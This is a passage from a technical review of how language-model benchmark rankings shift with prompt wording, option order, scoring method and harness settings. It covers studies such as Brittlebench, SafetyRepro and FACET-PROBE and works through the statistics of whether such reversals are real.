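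Evaluators can also report unreadable answers separately. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model to identify the final choice in each reply, without judging whether it is correct, and publishes the share of replies with one clear choice. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) measures how often a reply contains a permitted label. The Phi-3 models it tested scored close to 0% with some label styles, regardless of their size. The paper also concludes that instruction tuning makes models favour numbers, the opposite of what happened in Parupudi's digit configurations. Parupudi's digit result may therefore depend on the wording and the choice of models.

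Parupudi accepts that some readers will reject likelihood scoring for chat models and notes that dropping two of the 26 configurations would reduce the effect, leaving only gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b as winners. Evaluators still disagree about the method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) prefers likelihoods because they involve no extraction failures and give the same result every time. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses written answers and concedes that its scores may mix regional knowledge with the ability to follow a format. Hua and colleagues argue that likelihood scoring exaggerates how sensitive models are to prompts.

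### Do unstable items decide the ranking?

Parupudi's most ambitious claim is that the ranking of neighbouring models depends almost entirely on items they answer inconsistently. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and unstable otherwise. On average across the 12 models, 85% of items are unstable, 11% are stable and right, and 4% are stable and wrong.

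For each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking, Parupudi takes the items that are stable for both models and calculates

unstable share of the gap = 1 − (lead on items stable for both) / (lead on all items).

For example, gemma4-31b leads llama3.3-70b by 176 items overall but by only one on the stable items, so unstable items account for 175/176, or 99.4%, of the lead. The average share over the ten pairs with a gap is 95.7%. The eleventh pair, qwen3-14b and qwen3-32b, is tied on the full set as well.

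On the items that are stable for both models, five of the 11 pairs have identical results, four differ on a single item, and two have differences that cancel out. Parupudi calls the order of the ten pairs "manufactured" because one model's lead over the other disappears on these items.

But only 72 to 336 items, or 2% to 9% of the benchmark, are stable for both models of a pair. The average for the ten pairs with a gap is 154, or 4.2%. If each gap were spread evenly over all items, the unstable ones would account for 95.8% of it on average, simply because there are so many of them. That is almost exactly the published figure of 95.7%.

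Stable items separate neighbours even less than their small number would suggest, but the average hides this because it gives every pair equal weight. That includes gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, where one of the three items in the lead is stable. The neighbours' leads add up to about 1,225 items. An even spread would make about 53 of these stable, but only four are, so the unstable share is 99.7%.

The definition of stability can explain much of this. A stable item separates two models only if one gets it right in all 26 configurations and the other gets it wrong in all 26. If one model is right in 25 configurations and the other in only one, the item is unstable for both and drops out of the test, although it shows a large and consistent difference between them. A very weak configuration makes the requirement even harder to meet. If gemma4-31b scores 31% under likelihood scoring, it can't be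 stable and right on more than 31% of items, however reliably it answers the others in other configurations.

Counting only items that a model gets right in all six option orders, with plain letters and written answers, increases gemma4-31b's lead over llama3.3-70b from 4.8 points to 11.4. Under this requirement, only two pairs among the 12 models change order from the reference ranking, both because llama3.3-70b falls from second place to fourth. When the requirement covers all 26 configurations, gemma4-31b drops to eleventh with 3.7%. Apparent ties between neighbouring models therefore depend heavily on which configurations the requirement covers.

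Parupudi anticipates some of these objections, acknowledging that the stable sets are small and that a narrower selection of configurations would enlarge them, which might then separate some pairs. Parupudi also warns against relying on the confidence intervals, which include zero for all 11 pairs. In nine of those pairs no item favours one of the two models, so the interval could not have excluded zero. Parupudi claims only that the items neighbouring models answer stably do not establish their order, not that the models are equally capable.

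Parupudi points out that an item a model always gets wrong counts as stable. This is a reply to another possible objection, that unstable items are simply the hard ones, which ought to separate good models from bad ones. The averages support the reply, since wrong answers are no less stable than right ones. About 17% of the answers that are wrong in the reference configuration are wrong in all 26 configurations, and about 14% of those that are right in the reference configuration are right in all 26.

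A stronger test would repeat the comparison on the 18 configurations with letters and treat unreadable replies separately. Parupudi has published the results for every item, so other researchers could run this test without testing the models again. If neighbouring models still tied on a much larger set of stable items, the claim would be far more convincing.

### Shortened benchmarks keep the unstable items

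Running thousands of items is expensive, so some evaluators use a short version of a benchmark. Many selection methods favour items with high *discrimination*, meaning items that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. Parupudi measures an item's discrimination as the correlation, across models, between whether a model gets the item right and its overall accuracy in the reference configuration.

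Items that discriminate better between models tend to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.30). The 100 most discriminating items are unstable for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for the whole benchmark. Part of this link is to be expected, because items that almost all models get right, or almost all get wrong, cannot separate models, and answers to these items probably also change least.

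Shortening the benchmark also increases the number of models that rank first in at least one of the 26 configurations. The number is four for the full set, 5.1 on average for random sets of 100 items, and 5.7 for sets chosen to separate the models well. Most of the increase therefore comes from having fewer items. With 100 items and an accuracy near 80%, a score has a standard error of four points, while the top seven models are within about eight points of each other in the reference configuration.

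With only 12 models, the estimates of discrimination are also coarse. Just 36 items are clearly in the top 100, and 102 more tie for the remaining 64 places. Parupudi filled those places at random 200 times, and the number of winners ranged from four to seven. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortened benchmarks, cites separate evidence that unreliable item estimates from a small group of models can distort rankings.

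Selecting items at random avoids favouring the unstable ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tests how well short versions reproduce the full benchmark's ranking. Evaluators often need as many as 250 items to rank similar models consistently, and at that size random selection is competitive with specialised methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) proposes a refinement of random selection that is more accurate and uses fewer resources than methods that need many earlier test results. Both papers compare a short version with the full benchmark, so neither result guarantees that a short version's ranking will hold if the prompt format or scoring method changes.

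## How common are reversals across benchmarks?

Published reversal rates range from under 5% of model pairs to 63% of rankings and nine out of ten models, but these figures measure different things. As a share of model pairs, most results fall between about 5% and 35%. They tend to be low when only the question wording changes and higher when the scoring changes too.

### What "63% of cases" means

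*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the prompts of existing benchmarks in 15 ways that should leave the correct answer the same. Six change words, for example by adding typos, dropping small words or splitting words. Three pad the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, three add text such as a persona for the model, and three paraphrase the question. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word changes and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer the question.

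The main tests cover GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. The 63% refers only to the six open-weight models. A case is one change applied to one task, and it counts toward the 63% if there is any difference between the models' ranking after the change and their ranking on the original prompts.

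Six models make 15 pairs, and reversing a single pair is enough to change the ranking. If each pair had an independent 6.4% chance of reversing, at least one would reverse in 63% of cases (1 − 0.936¹⁵ = 0.63). The real share of reversed pairs is probably higher than 6.4%, since reversals tend to occur together. Averaged over the 15 changes, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking is 0.82 without solved examples in the prompt and 0.90 with them. For comparison, if one of six models moves two places, the correlation is 0.83 and 2 of the 15 pairs (13%) reverse.

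The rankings change most when the models lose unequal amounts. The worst word-level change lowers average accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points for all eight models, and the rank correlation with typos is 0.82. The worst padding lowers GPT-5's average by only 0.8 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6, the largest average fall without solved examples. The rank correlation drops to 0.67 with quotation marks and 0.63 with line breaks. With five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Qwen3-8B falls from 78.5% to 62.0% and Qwen3-4B from 75.7% to 68.5%, so the larger model goes from 2.8 points ahead to 6.5 behind. Some of these losses probably come from replies the harness could not parse. With solved examples and quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scores 10.7%, well below chance.

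Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They record whether the model is right on each item in each version of the prompt, and split the variance of these results into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The second part is large if the model gets the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. Suppose a model gets one item right in all four versions of a prompt and another right in only two. Its accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The variance within the first item is 0, and within the second it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. These average 0.125, so differences between prompt versions account for two thirds of the total variance.

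By this measure, the prompt accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once, so any random change in an answer counts as an effect of the prompt. They also don't measure reversals, because a change that hurts every model equally raises the share without altering the ranking.

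### When only the wording of the questions changes

Paraphrasing questions can lower scores while leaving rankings almost unchanged. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, keeping the answer options in their original order. They then drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and paraphrased questions, ranked the models by median accuracy across the mixtures, and compared this ranking with the original. Most models did worse on the mixtures (28 of the 34 on MMLU), but Kendall's tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, which means that fewer than one in twenty pairs of models changed order.

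The individual answers were much less stable. On average, models changed their answers to 15% to 30% of the questions across the six wordings.

The wide spread of average scores, from 24% to 87%, helps to explain why the ranking held. Six of the 34 models did no better than guessing. Pairing them with the other 28 gives 168 of the 561 pairs, and a paraphrase can hardly reverse any of these. The random mixtures also favour a stable ranking because each question gets its own wording, so a model's gains on some questions can offset its losses on others. In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, each test applies the same kind of change to every item. The result is good evidence that ordinary paraphrasing has little effect on the ranking of very unequal models, but weaker evidence about two leaders one point apart.

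Close scores explain the rank changes in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that scores 15 models with several prompts. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. If the 15 models were evenly spaced, they would be 0.017 apart, so a gain of 0.034 would bring a model level with the one two places above it. Models in the crowded middle moved by up to seven places, while the strongest and weakest models remained clearly apart.

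The rate of reversals can also differ between benchmarks within one study. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) uses 48 prompt formats to compare models on questions about images. No model kept a stable rank on two of the benchmarks. On two others, the leader stayed first while the models below it changed places. The ranking was most stable on a fifth benchmark, HRBench-4K.

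Different kinds of rewording can also expose different weaknesses. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether true mathematical statements were true, and used eight kinds of rewording. One kind turns a comparison around, for example from √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x. Another replaces a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 change places between these two kinds:

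| Kind of rewording | GPT-4o, failure rate and rank | Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure rate and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison turned around | 0.0%, joint 1st | 16.7%, 7th |
| Term replaced with its definition | 10.0%, 7th | 6.0%, 3rd |

These results come from 50 theorems, so Claude Sonnet's lead on definitions is only three errors against five. In a larger set of 103 theorems, tau between the model rankings for pairs of rewording types ranges from 0.00 to 0.91. The most extreme reversals involve the two smallest groups, which have 24 and 26 items, so one error changes a failure rate by about four points. Thomas and Thomas therefore advise caution with the low tau values. The groups also cover partly different theorems, so some of the disagreement comes from the items rather than the rewording.

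The models differ more clearly on the 43 theorems that all of them answered correctly in the original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at least one rewording for 18 of these theorems, compared with two for DeepSeek V3. When Thomas and Thomas sampled each answer eight times, nearly all of Haiku's failures recurred.

They also found that a few faulty paraphrases can reverse a ranking. Their check flags a paraphrase if most models fail it after answering the original correctly. In MathCheck, an existing mathematics benchmark, it found four incorrect paraphrases in 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to last among four models, because its answers had matched the wrong labels. They also audited 15 rewordings of logical connectives in their own dataset and found that 7 were wrong. Studies that rely on machine-written paraphrases can therefore count labelling errors as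 reversals.

### When the scoring changes too

Reversals are more frequent when evaluators also vary how they score the answers. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested how firmly alignment benchmarks support claims such as "A is safer than B". They compared Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B while varying the prompt template, the number of solved examples, the sampling temperature and the scoring method. Four benchmarks have 48 configurations each and CrowS-Pairs has 12, for a total of 612 test cells across the three models.

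For each pair of models, they count the configurations in which each one leads and divide the smaller count by the number of configurations. The rate is therefore the share of configurations that contradict the majority, and it cannot exceed 50%. The table shows the most divided of the three pairs in each case:

| Benchmark | What it tests | All configurations | Written answers only | Likelihood scoring only |
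|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| BBQ | social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| ToxiGen | recognising implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| XSTest | needless refusals | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25.0% | not available | 25.0% |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations contradict the other 25 on which model is more truthful, so two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree about half the time. Much of this disagreement comes from mixing two scoring methods. Likelihood scoring never reversed a pair on TruthfulQA, so it must have favoured the same model every time. The overall split can then be near even only if the other model won in about two thirds of the written-answer configurations.

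On other benchmarks, reversals persist even with a single scoring method. With written answers only, the reversal rate stays at 36.1% on both ToxiGen and XSTest. On XSTest, each of the six possible rankings of the three models occurs in at least one configuration. Five of the six still occur when the highest sampling temperature is excluded.

These rates are high partly because Li and colleagues report the most divided pair and count any lead, even a single item out of about 295. The three models are also similar in size. In a limited check, the researchers dropped a fifth of the TruthfulQA items, and the models' ranking stayed the same in all four configurations they tried, apart from one tie.

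Faults in the harness can cause much larger changes. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, first with each benchmark's own settings and then with a common harness that corrects faults and uses a language model to read the answers. They traced several extreme scores to a single setting:

- RedSage-Bench stops a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces one before it reaches an answer, so its replies were empty. Letting it finish, with enough tokens for its reasoning, raised its score by 85.9 points.
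- SecEval limits replies to five tokens, but GPT-5.4's provider rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the harness found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.
- One task in CTI-Bench leaves unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%.

Under the common harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Moves of this size occurred in 35 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark (44%). The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings ranges from −0.47 to 0.73. The lowest value comes from a benchmark with only 100 questions, but chance in the selection of questions does not explain the moves. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of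 three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, which suggests that the original harnesses often failed to parse its answers. Many of these changes in rank therefore correct faulty scores. They show how badly a published harness can misrank models, but not how often two sound configurations produce different rankings.

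A change in scoring can also reverse a ranking, even when the models' outputs stay the same. In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) scored 16 models on document parsing, which means turning an image of a page into structured text. They scored the same outputs against the same reference annotations in two file formats, JSON and Markdown. When they compared each page as one long string, changing the format reversed 10% of the 120 model pairs. When they first split the page into segments and matched each segment to part of the reference, changing the format reversed an average of 31.7% of pairs across comparisons, and at most 35.8%. The published tau values imply a slightly higher average, about 34%.

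The two formats divide the reference differently, so the scoring program can pair a correct segment with the wrong passage and give it almost no credit. GLMOCR ranked 2nd and RolmOCR 14th in one set-up, but they ranked 13th and 5th in another. Within a single format, changing the matching method reversed 9% to 20% of pairs. Afolabi and Lee report that none of these smaller rates is statistically significant, but they tested whether each rate exceeds 16.7%, a typical rate within one format, not whether it exceeds zero. Switching between three measures of text similarity had the least effect, with tau between 0.70 and 0.87.

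When an AI judge does the scoring, rewording the judge's prompt can change model rankings on some tasks but not on others. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording changed models' rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons on SQuAD v2, where the judge decides whether answers are correct, and in none on MTBench, where the judge rates conversations.

### What separates high rates from low ones

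*Measured or Real?* (2026) finds 16 reversals across four benchmarks, even with a strict definition that excludes reversals chance could explain. It scores models in 16 configurations, combining four instruction wordings with four option orders. It counts a reversal only if one model leads in one configuration, the other leads in another, and both leads have intervals that exclude zero, using intervals that cover every gap on the benchmark at once.

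| Study | What changes | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | one of 15 prompt changes | any change in the order of six models | 63% of cases |
| Lunardi and colleagues | paraphrased questions | reversed pairs, calculated from tau | under 5% |
| *MÖVE* | prompt | largest move by one of 15 models | 7 places |
| Thomas and Thomas | kind of rewording | agreement between two rankings | tau 0.00 to 0.91 |
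| Li and colleagues | template, examples, temperature and scoring | configurations against the majority, most divided pair | 25.0% to 47.9% |
| Berriche and colleagues | harness settings and faults | a move of three places on at least one of eight benchmarks | 9 of 10 models |
| Afolabi and Lee | reference format | reversed pairs | 10% for whole pages, 31.7% on average for segments |
| *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* | judge's prompt | changed rank positions | 0% on MTBench, 43.3% on SQuAD v2 |
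| *Measured or Real?* | prompt configuration | reversed pairs with both leads clear of zero | 16 reversals |

The reversal rate depends on how a reversal is defined and on how large the models' leads are compared with how much a new configuration changes them. Suppose a new configuration changes the gap between two models by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 1-point lead would then reverse 31% of the time and a 5-point lead 0.6% of the time. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the 5-point lead would reverse 27% of the time.

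The studies fit this pattern. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, the models' scores are widely spread and paraphrasing has small effects, while in *MÖVE* the effects are similarly small but many scores are close. Changing the scoring method or correcting a harness fault can shift one model by tens of points and leave another almost unchanged, which is enough to reverse large leads. Parupudi's 26 configurations, which also vary the scoring, reversed 29% of pairs on average, while reordering the sources in TKFQA reversed at most 8%. Small groups of items, as in *FormInv*, add random variation to every gap between scores. No study varies the spread of model scores, the number of items and the scoring method separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

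## Are the reversals just noise, scoring errors or a fault of weak models?

Noise, scoring errors and weak models each explain some reversals, but none explains all of them. Chance could have produced many of the reversals between models with close scores, including the change of leader in TKFQA. Rigid scoring makes rankings look more dependent on prompt wording than they are, but models also change their answers when the scoring is sound. Weak models change their answers more often than strong ones when the input order changes. Strong models also change theirs, and their scores are often so close that a few changed answers can reverse their ranking.

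### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its builders could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its accuracy on a sample of n questions has a standard error of

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n].

About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of p. For a model with an accuracy of 85% on TKFQA's 1,012 test questions, the standard error is 1.1 points, so a different sample could easily move its score by two points.

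The gap between two models has its own standard error. Let b be the share of items that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right. The gap is b − c, and because both models answer the same items, its standard error is

SE(gap) = √{[b + c − (b − c)²]/n}.

Suppose model A scores 85% on 1,000 items and model B scores 83%, with 60 items that only A gets right and 40 that only B gets right. The gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1.0 point, so it just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors. Someone who knew only the two scores would have to treat them as independent, which would raise the standard error to 1.6 points, and the same gap would not be significant.

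A test for a reversal compares the gaps in two configurations. For each item, write 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Do this in both configurations and subtract the second value from the first. The average of these differences is the change in the gap, and if s is their standard deviation,

SE(change) = s/√n.

If the change is more than about two standard errors from zero, the new configuration probably affects the two models differently.

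Two small leads in opposite directions do not establish a reversal. If two models are equally good in both configurations and chance affects each gap independently, the leader changes half the time. A significant change in the gap is better evidence, but a model may only have gone from six points ahead to half a point behind, and a half-point deficit could still be a tie. Establishing a reversal also requires both leads to be statistically distinguishable from zero, as *Measured or Real?* requires.

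### Is the change of leader in TKFQA real?

The standard errors for TKFQA depend on how many questions each model answered. Three of the seven closed models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, have scores that fit 800 answers better than 1,012. These three probably answered the 800 questions only once, although Chu and colleagues report averages of three runs. One answer in 800 is worth 0.125 points, so an average of three runs would usually fall between two multiples of 0.125, and none of the three models' 18 published accuracies does. The other four closed models do not show this pattern.

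The table compares o3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the two orders between which o3's lead changes most, treating the scores as independent:

| Order of sources | o3's lead, in points | SE if o3 answered 1,012 questions | SE if o3 answered 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, table, graph | +1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Graph, text, table | −2.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Change between the two | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Neither lead reaches two standard errors. The change in the gap is about two standard errors (2.0 with 1,012 questions and 1.9 with 800). But it is the largest change among 15 pairs of orders, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if the pair had been chosen in advance.

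A paired test could give a clearer result, because each model answered the same questions in both orders. Suppose each model switches between right and wrong on 10% of 1,012 questions, and the two models' switches are unrelated. The standard error of the change then falls to 1.4 points, less than a third of the observed 4.5-point change. If each model switches on more than about 27% of the questions, the change is no longer significant. The published totals are not enough to determine which case applies, so the reversal is plausible but not established.

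Chance is much less likely to explain the largest reversals, such as the 51-point shift between Qwen2.5-7B and LLaDA-8B when they had to answer before reasoning.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

A standard error over items indicates whether a result would hold on new questions, but not how often a model would change its answers if the evaluator reran the same questions. In *LLM regression testing*, an engineer's field note, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on 150 mathematics problems with an identical prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 10 of the 45 pairs of runs differed by at least three points. An evaluator who had changed the input order between two of those runs could have mistaken such a gap for an order effect. A paired test on the individual items detected no difference.

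The ten scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, while the formula for a sample of 150 questions gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The formula also includes the variation from drawing a new set of questions, whereas Arnob's questions stayed the same.

Strong models may vary even less on questions that are easy for them. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, put 2,336 science, mathematics and general knowledge questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. To watch for small changes over time, NinjaHawk kept only 78 questions that the model solved only some of the time. Its accuracy on these was 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1% in three successive ten-day periods, and neither change from the first period exceeded its standard error of 1.8 points.

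### Eighteen models and five kinds of order

A model's answers can change without any reordering, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a same-order control, in which the evaluator runs an identical prompt several times. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) introduced FACET-PROBE, an audit that includes such a control. It covers 18 vision-language models, including six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and 12 open-weight models.

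The audit rearranges five kinds of input: answer options, short evidence passages, ranked documents from a search, sets of images, and mixed sequences of text and images. Paruchuri and colleagues drew six random orders for each item, repeating some when fewer than six existed, and gave the same orders to every model. The audit included more than 400,000 trials on 12 datasets. An item counts as flipped if its six answers are not all the same in content, so a new letter for the same option does not count.

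These are the flip rates, in per cent, for the commercial models, for the largest and smallest Qwen models, and for all 18 on average:

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
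| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| All 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

Which model is most consistent depends on which input is reordered. ChatGPT 5.5 has the lowest flip rate for options, at 9%, and Gemini-Pro 3.1 has the lowest for documents, at 8%. ChatGPT 5.5's lead on options is only two points on about 400 items, which chance could explain. Its weakness on documents is much clearer, as it flips on 26% of those items and ranks eighth, behind four open-weight models. Testing option order alone would therefore misrepresent its consistency.

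Flip rates measure how consistently a model answers, and a model can be consistently wrong, so a change in the flip-rate ranking is not a reversal in the accuracy ranking. Paruchuri and colleagues ranked the six commercial models again using only items with the same answer in all six orders, and the ranking did not change. Parupudi, by contrast, found that neighbouring models tie on stable items, but those items also had to be stable across prompt formats and scoring methods.

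### How much of a flip rate is due to order?

For the same-order control, Paruchuri and colleagues ran the original order six times and calculated the flip rate in the same way. The excess due to order is then

excess = flip rate across six orders − flip rate across six identical prompts.

Both rates come from six answers per item, so they should be about equal if order has no effect. With the temperature set to 0, the two Gemini models gave these results on two medical datasets:

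| Input and dataset | Model | Same order six times | Six orders | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, MedFrameQA | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3% | 10% | 7 |
| Images, MedFrameQA | Gemini-Flash 3 | 10% | 14% | 4 |
| Passages, MedXpertQA | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 20% | 9 |
| Passages, MedXpertQA | Gemini-Flash 3 | 15% | 21% | 6 |

The excess makes up 70% of Gemini-Pro's flips on images and 45% on passages, but only 29% of Gemini-Flash's flips on each. On the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it makes up 51% to 75%. All the excesses are positive, which supports a real effect of order. But Gemini-Flash's two excesses in the table are each less than 1.5 standard errors, assuming that the control used the full sets of 195 and 150 items and that the rates are independent.

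At higher temperatures, random changes hide most of the effect of order. When the options are reordered, Gemini-Pro's excess falls from 5.2 points at temperature 0 to an average of 1.7 at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The effect does not disappear, however, because the swing in accuracy between orders, corrected for random variation, falls only from 13.4 to 10.2 points.

The full control covers only the Gemini models, but random variation differs greatly between models. In a smaller check, Paruchuri and colleagues sent each prompt three times to all six commercial models. The three answers differed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 19% to 31% for the other five. Some of this gap may come from the settings, because the Anthropic and OpenAI interfaces do not accept a temperature of 0 for these models. ChatGPT 5.5's answers differed in 29% of cases, more than its average flip rate across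 different orders in the main audit. The check must therefore have used a less stable mix of items, so subtracting its rates from the audit's flip rates would be meaningless.

Replacing each single answer with the majority of three changed the six models' flip rates by at most four points. If most flips were random, voting should have removed more of them. But a vote of three does little when a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, so this is weaker evidence against random noise than the same-order control.

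### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

A model can give the same answer twice and get different scores if the scoring program accepts only one form of it. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They first used rigid scoring methods, including likelihood scoring for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and word overlap with the reference answer for NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. Under word overlap, "Fifty years" gets only partial credit when the reference is "50 years". They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether written replies matched the reference answers.

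The table gives the average Spearman correlation between model rankings under different templates, using the same models for both scoring methods:

| Benchmark | Models | Rigid or rule-based scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
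| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | not available | 0.81 |

On ARC-Challenge, the rigid method scored Gemma-2-9B between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced this to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 cannot span more than about 2.4 points.) The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the steadier results are not only due to newer models handling varied prompts better.

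The steadiness of rankings depends on whether the scoring recognises correct answers in different forms, which does not always require an AI judge. MATH's ordinary scoring program simplifies each expression and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the reference, and its rankings are as steady as the judge's.

But better scoring did not make every ranking stable. On GPQA Diamond, the judged rankings of the four open models had an average correlation of only 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they are clearly stronger than the open ones, and models that far apart rarely swap places.

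Individual answers also remained unstable. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions overall and 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Its correctness therefore changed between templates on 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, although Hua and colleagues cite the same results as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness.

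The experiment does not address much of the evidence for reversals. None of its multiple-choice templates changes the order of the options or whether the model reasons before or after answering. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it also switches from likelihoods to written answers when it introduces the judge, so it does not show how well a simple extraction rule would have scored those answers. In *SafetyRepro*, reversals remained common on several benchmarks when the comparison included only written answers.

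### What an AI judge assumes

Using a judge instead of a rigid program assumes that the judge makes few mistakes and does not favour any model. The human check supports the first assumption for most of these benchmarks. Agreement between the judge and the students, corrected for chance, was 0.92 overall (1 is perfect) but 0.67 for NarrativeQA. The students agreed with one another only slightly more there (0.69), so some of NarrativeQA's answers are ambiguous. The check used only one model per benchmark, so it cannot rule out that the judge is more lenient towards some models. However, scores on ARC-Challenge barely changed when GPT-4o-mini was the judge instead, so a strong preference is unlikely on that benchmark.

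The remedy also assumes that the judge's verdicts don't depend on how its prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that rewording the judge's prompt left model ranks unchanged on one task but often changed them on another. Judging is safer when the judge only has to match a short answer to a reference, as in Hua and colleagues' tests, than when it has to decide which long reply is better.

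Finally, if a judge accepts any clear answer, the score no longer measures whether the model can follow a format. This is right for a test of knowledge, but when another program has to read the output, a correct answer in the wrong format is a real failure.

FACET-PROBE needed a judge for its mixed text-and-image inputs because many of the answers are whole paragraphs. The wording of the answers differed between orders for 81% to 99% of the items, and the judge separated changes in meaning from rephrasing. On 181 questions with short reference answers, the Gemini models' flip rates were 5 to 11 points higher with the judge than with a program that checked only whether correctness changed. Part of this gap arises because the judge counts a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, while the program does not.

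Some reorderings also change the correct answer. In Mantis-Eval, a set of questions about several images, 52 of the 70 items refer to an image by its position. If a question is about the second image, a model should change its answer when another image moves into second place. Paruchuri and colleagues removed such items; otherwise they would have counted correct changes of answer as instability.

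### Are weak models to blame?

FACET-PROBE provides the strongest evidence that the reversals are a fault of weak models. Paruchuri and colleagues estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a statistical method that infers model ability and question difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Across the 18 models, the Spearman correlation between ability and average flip rate was about −0.95, meaning that weaker models tended to have higher flip rates.

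Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. An item cannot flip if the model gets it right in all six orders. If a model's average accuracy is a, at most a fraction 6(1 − a) of the items can have a wrong answer in any order, so a model that is right 99% of the time can flip on at most 6% of them. A model that guesses at random among five options will flip on almost every item. The ability estimates and the flip rates also come from the same answers, and the 18 models belong to only seven families. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore describe the correlation as a summary of these models, not a general law.

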